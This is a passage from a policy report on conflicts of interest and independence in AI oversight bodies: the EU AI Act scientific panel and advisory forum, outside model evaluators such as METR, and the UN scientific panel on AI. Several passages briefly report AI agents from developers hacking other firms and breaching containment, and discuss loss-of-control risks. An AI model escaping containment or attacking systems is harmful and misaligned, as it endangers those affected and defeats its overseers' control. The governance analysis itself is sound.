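Suppose panel members discover that a new model can break into hospital networks without help, and the panel alerts the AI Office. Within two weeks of receiving a complete alert, the office must decide whether to act, though the panel cannot force it to act against the developer. The office can demand documents, evaluate the model, take stronger measures or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks begin only when that information arrives.

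An alert needs the support of a majority of all 60 members, not just of those who vote. If 12 members did not vote because of conflicts of interest, an alert would need 31 of the remaining 48 votes, or nearly two-thirds. If developer employees held 20 seats and all voted against an alert, it would need 31 of the other 40 votes. In either case, a group far short of a majority could make it much harder to warn the AI Office about a model.

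The panel can also seek information from a developer. A rapporteur needs the support of at least 20 members and must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request is limited to what is necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to decide and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission can formally demand the information from the company.

Only the rapporteur and the contributors, usually two, may read the reply. A developer's trade secrets would therefore reach about three people, none of whom could be a competitor's employee. Warner's board, by contrast, might include a rival's engineer.

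These safeguards leave the Commission with considerable control. It chooses the rapporteur after consulting the chair, and the AI Office can refuse the request. The rules do more to make the panel independent of developers than of the Commission.

### The panel's work in October and November 2026

The panel soon had a serious case to consider. On 14 October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* reported on the AI Office's response to incidents at AI companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that the office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, and that lawyers disagreed about how far the AI Act applied.

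Five days before the Euronews report, the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president. They discussed incidents in which people lost control of models, how well people can monitor what models are doing, and AI that helps improve itself.

The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from both companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Because the office made the requests itself, the panel did not need 20 supporters.

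An OpenAI employee on the panel would have helped write questions for her own employer and its close competitor. She could have withdrawn, as Heather Adkins of Google did when the Cyber Safety Review Board investigated Microsoft. The EU's rule made withdrawal unnecessary by keeping developer employees off the panel.

It also meant that nobody on the panel worked at either company, where staff would know which records showed how an agent escaped. The panel can learn some of this through hearings. If at least three members ask for a hearing, the chair may have the secretariat arrange one, and the secretariat must publish the names of the participants and the conclusions.

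On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time. The AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions, and they discussed what work to begin on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

### Two versions of the independence test

The regulation requires an expert, during the term, to be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The 2025 call for candidates leaves out that last clause and bars candidates from working for a provider or having a contract with one, either when they apply or during their term.

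The call's version is clearer but would be absurd if the Commission took it literally. A professor who pays €20 a month for a chatbot could be ineligible because she has a contract with a provider. So could everyone on the staff of a university that releases its own language model, because the Act's definition of a provider is broad enough to include the university. The Commission needs an exception for ties that don't matter, and the regulation contains one.

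But the exception also allows cases that are harder to judge. Suppose a computer scientist has a €5,000 contract to improve a developer's speech-recognition software. She could reasonably say the work is unrelated to the dangers of the company's most advanced model, but the company might offer her a larger contract next year. The regulation does not specify how large or how closely related a contract must be before it "could affect" her independence.

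It is also unclear whether the qualification covers employment as well as contracts. If it does, an engineer at a company that sells AI software to dentists might be eligible; otherwise, any job with a provider rules a candidate out.

The regulation is the binding law, but it requires the Commission to choose experts using the criteria in the call, so the call's stricter wording probably applied to the selection of the first 60 members. A member who signed a small contract after joining would have a stronger argument that the regulation's looser wording applied.

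Neither version bars members from owning shares in a developer. Applicants must declare current investments of more than €10,000 in a company with an interest in the panel's work, or any investment that carries at least 5% of the voting rights. Commission staff then decide whether there is a conflict of interest. Section 208 is stricter about shares above its exempt limits.

In other ways the EU form is broader than US law. It covers the interests of a member's parents, which section 208 does not. It also asks about the past five years of:

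- jobs, consulting and unpaid posts;
- seats on companies' scientific advisory boards;
- research support for the applicant or the applicant's institution, including non-monetary support;
- expert testimony, and positions in which the applicant defended an opinion on the panel's subject.

The question about research support should reveal any free computing time from a developer. The question about testimony would have revealed that Neal Benowitz had worked as a witness against tobacco companies. The question about defending an opinion can reveal bias even when no money is involved.

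A declared interest does not automatically disqualify anyone. If Commission staff find a conflict, they can reject the applicant or exclude them from particular meetings, drafting work or votes. Staff also check applicants' publications and other public information, whereas the FDA relies on what its advisers report.

### Former developer staff and evaluation specialists

Neither version of the test includes a look-back period. Someone who left a developer just before the 14 September 2025 deadline could still apply, although she would have to disclose the job on the form.

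The members include two former OpenAI employees, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton. Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, less than a year before the deadline. He joined the panel about 19 months after leaving, which would have satisfied even a rule modelled on the tobacco committee's 18-month ban.

Former employees may still own shares in the company they left, and they often remain bound by confidentiality agreements. Those agreements are contracts, so the call's wording would exclude many former employees if the Commission applied it literally. The regulation would instead require the Commission to consider whether the agreement could affect the person's work. It might do so if, for example, the agreement stopped her from telling the panel about a weakness she had seen in her former employer's security.

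Evaluation specialists raise a different difficulty because the independence test applies to the expert, not the expert's employer. If a testing organisation signs a contract with a developer, its staff are not themselves parties to it, even if the organisation depends on developers for access to models. Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release.

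These appointments suggest that the Commission does not automatically exclude people who recently worked for a developer or who work for an organisation that tests developers' models. That is sensible if the panel is to understand advanced models, but it makes restrictions on individual tasks important. A member whose organisation tested a model should not lead the panel's investigation of that model, since an alert could imply that the organisation had missed something.

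The Commission publishes members' biographies and declarations of interest, so outsiders can check which ties it accepted. They would find it harder to check how it handled those ties, because the regulation does not require the Commission to publish its reasons for clearing a member or to list the tasks it excluded a member from.

### Industry money in academic AI research

Most panel members work in academia, but academics can also receive industry money. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) warned the Commission about this in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, published in September 2024, before the Commission had adopted the regulation. The ICCL argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly. It said the Commission could not manage the resulting conflicts of interest and should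 appoint only people who had none.

ICCL also warned that companies could challenge enforcement decisions in court if the panel was not impartial. It cited a March 2024 judgment in the drug company D&A Pharma's case against the Commission. A developer that had just been fined could show a much more immediate injury than the cigarette companies that challenged the FDA's advisers.

The number of academics a strict rule would exclude depends on how many have industry ties. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which ICCL cited, was an early attempt to measure those ties. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for money from 14 technology companies. They could not find enough information about many of the professors, so the table also shows the lowest and highest possible shares.

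| Group and type of tie | Share of professors with known funding | Possible share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| All 267 professors: direct research funding or awards | 52% | 29% to 73% |
| All 267 professors: any financial tie | 84% | 47% to 91% |
| 49 authors of papers on AI ethics: direct research funding or awards | 58% | 39% to 71% |
| 49 authors of papers on AI ethics: any financial tie | 97% | 65% to 98% |

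The last column shows the result if none of the professors with missing information had a tie, and then if all of them did. "Any financial tie" covers a whole career, so a student internship 20 years earlier would count. The four universities are among the richest and best connected in the field, and Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged that their results might not apply elsewhere.

The more recent *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) gives a much lower figure because it counts papers rather than people. It examines about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded about 10% of the papers published from 2018 to 2022. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded 51%.

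The 10% is a minimum, because the researchers relied on the acknowledgements in papers, where authors sometimes forget to mention a funder. The figure may also leave out free access to models and computing power. The data end in 2022, before the boom that followed ChatGPT, so the present share could be quite different.

The two results are compatible. If a professor publishes ten papers and a company funds one, she has a financial tie even though only a tenth of her papers have industry money. Together, the results suggest that the Commission could exclude people with current company grants and still find 60 good experts. Excluding everyone who had ever taken industry money would be much harder, since Abdalla and Abdalla could confirm the absence of such a tie for only one of the 49 ethics authors.

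ICCL thought an independent panel would be easy to fill because the Commission and national governments already fund excellent academics. Those grants could make some professors reluctant to criticise the Commission, much as Scott Pruitt feared with EPA grants. The independence test does not address this risk because it covers only ties to providers.

Researchers do not always recognise their own ties, which is a problem for any system based on declarations. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) examined 227 papers whose authors had declared no competing interests and found that 42% had industry ties they could have disclosed. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes authors who named a company as a funder but still declared no competing interests, and suggests they thought the money was irrelevant to their work.

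Those findings come mainly from research on social media and other technology, and journals often ask only a general question about competing interests. The panel's form should work better because it asks about specific kinds of support and gives dates. But it still relies on applicants knowing, for example, that a developer has donated computing time to their department.

### The Advisory Forum

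ICCL suggested that if the Commission could not find enough AI experts without conflicts of interest, those with conflicts could join the Advisory Forum, which does not bar members from having ties to developers. Article 67, also on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, smaller and larger firms, but it sets no numbers.

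The European Commission chose the 174 members from more than 700 applications. The five permanent members are the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, plus three European standards organisations. The Forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, and the Commission has to consult it when preparing requests for technical standards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026).

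Civil-society groups have criticised both the delay in setting up the Forum and its membership. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not announce the members until June 2026. In April 2026 a group of organisations complained that the AI Office had not explained the delay (Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, 2026). Meanwhile the Commission was preparing guidelines on high-risk AI systems without the Forum's advice.

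Only 36 of the Advisory Forum's 174 members represent registered non-profit organisations, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). ECNL, which campaigns for civil society and has a staff member on the Forum, argued that this share, about a fifth, was too small. But the figure does not prove that the Commission broke the Act's rule, which requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, because universities would normally count as non-commercial too.

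Members listed as academics or civil-society representatives may also have ties to technology companies. The article *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* found that at least nine such members of an earlier EU expert group belonged to institutions with funding from large technology companies. A professor whose laboratory depends on a developer could help make the Forum look balanced while offering a view similar to the company's.

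In November 2026 the Forum's members elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and one to represent non-commercial views. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* names Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European branch as the non-commercial co-chair. The other is Catarina Nunes Santos of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI-powered analytics, whose job would probably keep her off the Scientific Panel.

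At the same meeting, the panel's chair and vice-chair explained their work to the Forum, and members discussed AI companions and AI agents. Developers and campaigners can use the Forum to tell the Commission what they know, but neither group can vote on an alert. If a consumer organisation on the Forum finds that a model is dangerous, it has to persuade either the AI Office to act or 31 panel members to vote for an alert.

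## Evaluation specialists: an independence standard and its critics

The EU's independence test allowed Marius Hobbhahn to join the Scientific Panel, although the organisation he co-founded has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Many evaluation specialists outside the developers are in a similar position. They are not affiliated in the ordinary sense, because no developer employs them, but they need a company's permission to study its unreleased models. A toxicologist, by contrast, can buy a cigarette and analyse it without the manufacturer's consent.

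Warner's bill lists evaluation specialists separately, so the Secretary of Commerce could appoint them without deciding whether they count as affiliated, though they would still have the same ties to developers. Those ties matter more as governments plan to rely on outside testers. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

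### What evaluators need from developers

Of the ways evaluators depend on developers, access is the hardest to avoid. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, worked at Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They needed an invitation to do this work. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

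Developers also choose which outside testers to invite. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rest on companies' own tests or on testers they select. A developer might never invite an organisation known for harsh reports, or might not invite it back.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, but other evaluators may depend on fees. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let developers pay their own auditors. An auditor that earned most of its income from one developer could hardly afford to lose that client.

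Donations are the main alternative, but Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes them as unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes a common fund that developers would pay into. This would make it harder for one company to punish a critical report by withholding payment, though the money would still come from the industry.

Anthropic gave METR free tokens, the units of text that companies use to measure how much customers use their models. METR used them mostly to analyse data. This is a small benefit compared with a salary, but an organisation running thousands of long tests could find free computing expensive to replace.

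People also move between developers and evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with the company.

Developers can own part of an evaluator too. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its outside assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire is assessing a competitor of one of its shareholders.

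### What METR could and could not report

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. One of METR's main measures, an Anthropic index based on benchmark scores, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up was closer to 1.3 or 3.

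METR could interview the staff who build a company's models and compare what the company tells the public with what it writes privately. Outsiders cannot do either, though they can run benchmarks on released models.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but said the speed-up was less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

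METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

METR had already criticized Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought too small and poorly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since.

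Three months later Anthropic let METR's staff in for the longer assessment, so public criticism had not ended METR's access. But METR had accepted the company's main conclusion in May and did so again in November. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have been as welcoming if METR had found its models dangerous.

Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

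METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it. This is a limitation because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

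An evaluator on an advisory board could face the same limitation. A METR employee on Warner's board might know more about Anthropic's research than anyone else outside the company, but she would presumably have to keep the redacted evidence from her fellow members. An Anthropic engineer would have much the same problem. A government security clearance would not release either of them from a duty of confidentiality to a private company.

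### What the AI Evaluator Forum requires

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published a voluntary standard called AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations. The nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. METR and Transluce have used the standard, which includes a checklist for evaluators to complete.

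AEF-1 requires that the developer of the system under test "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A small shareholding might not count as control, but the evaluator must disclose equity stakes, including those held by the developer's competitors.

The checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. There is also a general duty to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. These provisions forbid only control by the developer under test and otherwise rely mainly on disclosure.

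The AI Evaluator Forum set out its position on payment and publication in a September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a member of METR's policy staff. The letter applies to evaluators who work inside the companies that build the most advanced models. It says they should not accept payment that depends on their findings or have "other significant commercial business" with those companies. An ordinary fixed fee for an evaluation would be acceptable.

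Under the letter, companies should also let evaluators publish their findings and evidence. Any redaction should be time-limited and protect only certain critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information was much broader. Its stated reason for using that right might still have met the letter's test, since details that could help a rival catch up are often intellectual property. But METR began its work a month before the letter came out, on terms that did not hold Anthropic to such a test.

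### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has published two critiques of the Forum. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), posted on November 28, questioned the funding of the Forum's members and their staff's links to developers. People involved with the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and, on December 3, published a list of what he considered its loopholes.

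**Recent and future jobs.** The word "simultaneously" supports his objection, because a tester who left a developer last week, or who has an offer to start there next week, can truthfully answer no. METR answered no for its Anthropic assessment, although one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. Such talks would be enough to create a conflict for a government adviser under section 208.

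However, METR disclosed the talks in the disclosure section of its own assessment, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. An evaluator can therefore disclose more than the checklist covers, but the public then depends on each organisation to think of doing so. According to Bak-Coleman, the AEF-1 checklist for the METR report Cunningham worked on did not mention his recent job at OpenAI.

Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion, and the company listed him as a contributor to its safety documentation for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

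None of these facts shows that anyone softened a finding, and former staff are often useful because they know how a developer works. The Forum could easily close the gap by adding a look-back period and a question about discussions of future jobs. The scientific journal PNAS, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

AEF-1 bans only the developer under test from controlling the organisation that assesses it. OpenAI could in theory control an organisation that assesses Anthropic, provided the organisation disclosed OpenAI's stake. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so that case illustrates the gap but does not prove that anyone has exploited it.

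The Forum's September letter is stricter because it rules out evaluators "owned or governed by" any of the leading AI companies. This seems to address the objection, though a minority stake like Anthropic's might not count as ownership. The Forum could clarify this by adding the letter's broader wording to AEF-1 and specifying what percentage stake counts as ownership.

Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister. In this example, their father has also invested in the developer, and the father's charity funds the evaluator's organisation. As Bak-Coleman reads the checklist, none of its specific questions would reveal these ties.

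AEF-1 does not ask about the interests of close relatives such as a sister or father, and Section 208 does not cover them either. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts probably would, since few people would think a father's investment irrelevant. A question about close relatives would improve AEF-1, but this gap is less serious than the one on employment.

Some wealthy people invest in AI companies and also give to charities that fund evaluators. Bak-Coleman compares this to investors in oil companies funding the groups that monitor those companies. He argues that AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies.

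A donor's shares in a developer tie an evaluator to that developer less closely than direct payment would. The donor may have given money because she fears the technology, and she may never see a draft report. But an evaluator whose largest donor has billions of dollars invested in one developer has reason to worry about the donor's reaction to a finding that would wipe out much of that investment.

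Bak-Coleman's argument is therefore strongest as a claim about appearances. METR's own policy uses a similar test, based on whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former developer staff have sold theirs. Those steps could remove a personal profit motive, but the charity might still hold the shares. The public cannot judge any of this unless the evaluator discloses it.

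An evaluator may soften a report in the hope of being invited back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this, and he is largely right, because a standard for evaluators cannot oblige a developer to invite anyone back. The September letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions and calls for funding that would continue despite a dispute. But a company that dislikes a report can still drop the evaluator by saying that it wants a different kind of expertise next year.

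METR's experience suggests that an evaluator can criticise a developer and still keep its access. It does not show how often evaluators censor themselves, or how many critics were never invited. Developers will continue to choose who gets access unless the law gives evaluators a right to it or a public body assigns evaluators to companies.

### Licensed evaluators under the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. The bill would make some outside testing mandatory and require the testers to be independent.

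Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they were following their own published safety plans. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need assessments from an "independent verification organization". A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organisations.

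The developer could pay for the annual audits, but neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The ban would stop a developer from hiring an auditor it partly owned. It would not stop Goodfire from auditing OpenAI, because Anthropic would not be a party to the audit. It also does not seem to prevent an auditor from earning 90% of its income from one client.

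The test for a licence is broader, because an applicant would have to show independence from "the artificial intelligence industry", not just from the company it assesses. The Under Secretary would have to write rules requiring licensed organisations to report where their money comes from and to check their staff and leaders for ties. If a later change compromised an organisation's independence, the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence.

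| Tie | AEF-1 | FRONTIER Act: annual auditor | FRONTIER Act: licensed organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer under test controls the evaluator | Forbidden | Forbidden | Incompatible with independence from the industry |
| A rival developer owns a small stake | Must be disclosed | Not covered by the ban | Depends on how the Under Secretary defines independence |
| A tester left the developer last month | No specific question | Not covered by the ban | Depends on the rules for checking staff |
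| A major donor owns shares in the developer | No required disclosure, in Bak-Coleman's view | Not covered by the ban | The organisation must report its funding sources |

The last column could address most of Bak-Coleman's objections, but only if the Under Secretary wrote demanding rules. The bill's definitions do not specify what the AI industry includes. If it includes investors and the charities they fund, many existing evaluators might not qualify. If it includes only developers, an evaluator funded largely by one company's shareholders could get a licence.

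The bill would also give evaluators a reason to be strict. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risks, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer had failed to make. An evaluator afraid of displeasing a client would then also have to worry that leniency could lose the organisation its licence. But evaluators might also protect themselves by listing every conceivable fault, which would make the serious ones harder to notice.

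Licensing evaluators also carries a risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. After an accident, a company might defend itself by citing a licensed evaluator's approval, even if the evaluator never tested for what went wrong.

The Under Secretary would have to create procedures for forming expert panels, each concerned with one or more catastrophic risks, to advise on granting and revoking licences. The provision sets no rules on who may sit on them. Suppose one panel advises on tests of whether AI systems help with biological weapons. An employee of a licensed organisation and a developer's biologist would both understand the tests, but the licensed organisation would gain if the panel turned a competitor away, and the developer might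 prefer the more lenient applicant.

### Whether a licensed evaluator could help set testing standards

Both bills are proposals. If Congress passed versions of each, a specialist from a licensed organisation might be a candidate for Warner's board. Whether she could properly take part would depend on the decision being made.

Suppose the board has to decide whether a model that can break into a small company network is dangerous enough for the law to cover. An evaluator on the board would know whether success in a simulation predicts success in a real attack. Her employer would gain if more models needed testing, but so would every other evaluation organisation. If she were a special government employee, the exemption for outside jobs in matters of general applicability might let her vote. But if only two or three organisations were licensed, the decision could have a "special or distinct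 effect" on each, in which case the exemption would not apply.

Suppose the board then has to choose which simulated network to use, and her employer built one of the options. The choice could bring her employer years of work or make its product worthless. It could also affect her employer's licence, because applicants under the FRONTIER Act would have to submit their planned methods, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if technology made those methods obsolete. She should not vote on that choice, even if her employer is a nonprofit and its test is the best one.

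An evaluation specialist might also be biased towards testing in general. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for rigorous outside assessment of leading AI companies. Miles Brundage runs an institute for AI verification and evaluation, and one of his co-authors, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce. People who believe in outside testing naturally work for organisations that do it, so their jobs are not evidence of bad faith. But a board that took all its advice on testing from such people might overlook cheaper or more effective precautions, such as better security.

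The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a rule for their guideline panels that would suit a licensed evaluator on an advisory board. A panellist with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. The evaluator could likewise disclose her employer's interest, explain how each test works and where it fails, and leave the choice to others.

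If the board's only evaluation specialist had to abstain, members without her expertise would choose between the tests, and some of them might work for developers. At least one voting specialist should therefore come from somewhere that neither sells tests nor needs a licence, such as a university or a government laboratory. That specialist might still need developers' permission to study their newest models, unless the government could provide access.

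## The United Nations panel: personal capacity without published interests

The EU bars developer employees from its Scientific Panel and publishes its members' declarations of interest. The United Nations has done neither for its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose 40 members took their seats in February 2026.

The panel summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires a "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" report every year and allows shorter briefs. Unlike the EU panel, it has no power to send an alert to a regulator. But many governments have few AI specialists of their own and may rely heavily on its reports.

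### How the UN chose the members

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call in autumn 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, Inquirer Plus reported. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed them.

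Because the list had exactly as many names as seats, the Assembly could not choose among candidates, as the US Consumer Product Safety Commission can when it picks seven scientists from 21 nominees. States had considered having a separate committee of 20 appoint the members, under a May 2025 draft described in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The United States later objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

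The final text allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation, and it bars UN employees from serving. The UN General Assembly's draft of 24 June 2025 limited only nationality, and its draft of 17 July limited only affiliation. The same cap on affiliation would have prevented the EU from appointing three academics from one Cambridge research centre.

The cap on nationality is weaker than it looks because scientists can work outside their own country. The United Nations' official list, *Panel Members*, gives only two members as American, but eight hold posts at US universities. The cap on affiliation doesn't limit the industry as a whole, since twenty companies with two employees each could fill every seat without breaking it.

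Members serve for three years without pay, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. Most attended two or three meetings a week while drafting their first report. An employer that values the panel can count those hours as part of a member's job, but a self-employed researcher has to work them unpaid. The US pipeline committees have had a similar problem since Congress ended their members' daily pay.

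### Eight members with company posts

The official list shows eight members who currently hold a post at a company, a fifth of the panel.

| Member | Company post | Other post on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind | None |
| Maximilian Nickel | Research director at Meta | None |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya | None |
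| Silvio Savarese | Chief scientist at Salesforce | Professor at Stanford University |
| Andrei Neznamov | Managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank | Chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission |
| Román Orús | Co-founder and chief science officer of Multiverse Computing | Professor at a Spanish research centre |
| Awa Bousso Dramé | Chief executive of CoastGIS | None |
| Tuka Alhanai | Founding partner of Ghamut, an AI services firm | Leads research at New York University Abu Dhabi |

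Among these employers, a rule on testing the most advanced models would matter far more to Google and Meta than to CoastGIS, which advises governments. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries when states were designing the panel, counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies (Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*).

The list identifies Jian Wang as the founder of Alibaba Cloud and Vukosi Marivate as a co-founder of Lelapa AI, but does not show whether either still owns shares. Leslie Teo leads work on a large language model at AI Singapore, but a count of company posts excludes him because AI Singapore is a public programme.

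Business groups had asked for members like these. In its comments on the first draft, the International Chamber of Commerce argued that many breakthroughs come from companies, so the panel needed scientists involved in that work (ICC (2025)). That is a good reason to hear from company scientists, but a weaker reason to make them full members of a panel that only reviews existing research, since they could explain their published results as outside witnesses.

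All 40 members serve "in their personal capacity", so Nickel does not speak for Meta and Meta may not instruct him, though he still works there. A US special government employee must also give her own judgment rather than her employer's, but section 208 can require her to withdraw when her employer has money at stake. The UN resolution calls for the same independence but has no rule on withdrawal.

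### What members must disclose

The duty to disclose interests changed as states negotiated.

| Text (2025) | Duty on candidates | What they disclose |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, March | Mandatory | Interests "that may affect impartiality or independence" |
| Second revision, June | Encouraged | "All actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest" |
| Third revision, 24 June | Mandatory | "All conflicts of interest" |
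| Adopted resolution, 26 August | Mandatory | "All conflicts of interest" |

The UN General Assembly's second revised draft had the broadest wording but only encouraged candidates to follow it. When negotiators made the duty binding again, they dropped "potential and perceived". From the second revision on, the duty also continued after appointment.

Suppose a professor on the panel is discussing a job with a developer. The June wording plainly covered this as a potential conflict. Under the adopted text, she might think she has no conflict until she accepts the offer. She would probably be wrong, because the resolution adds that conflicts could include any interest that "may affect" impartiality. But she makes that judgment herself unless somebody asks her about specific ties, as the EU does on its form.

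The resolution calls for donations to the panel to be "made public in the interest of full transparency", but it does not require anyone to publish the members' disclosures. It also does not specify who reviews the disclosures or what happens if they reveal a serious conflict.

They also left the panel to write its own procedures. At a General Assembly briefing on 19 June 2026, the EU's representative asked how it managed conflicts, given that many members had ties to technology companies, AI labs or national research institutes. Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist who co-chairs the panel, listed its safeguards, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026):

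- continuing disclosure of conflicts of interest;
- confidentiality arrangements;
- limited roles for the people who support members;
- strict limits on who can see documents or attend meetings.

She said members also raise concerns about undue influence among themselves. She called interest in the panel's work healthy, but distinguished it from interference.

Most of these measures target outsiders. They would help stop a company from obtaining a draft, but an employee of that company who sits on the panel already has it. Neither Ressa's answer nor the UN's FAQ mentions recusal, a committee to judge conflicts, or publication of members' declarations.

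Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who is the panel's other co-chair, told the Assembly that each member could read the whole report before publication and have an objection recorded at the end. Nobody recorded an objection to the first report. No member can veto a finding, so the eight with company posts could not have blocked one even together. But they could have softened the wording, because members tried to reach consensus. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and acknowledged that consensus pulled the text toward the centre.

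### Documented ties and claims about influence

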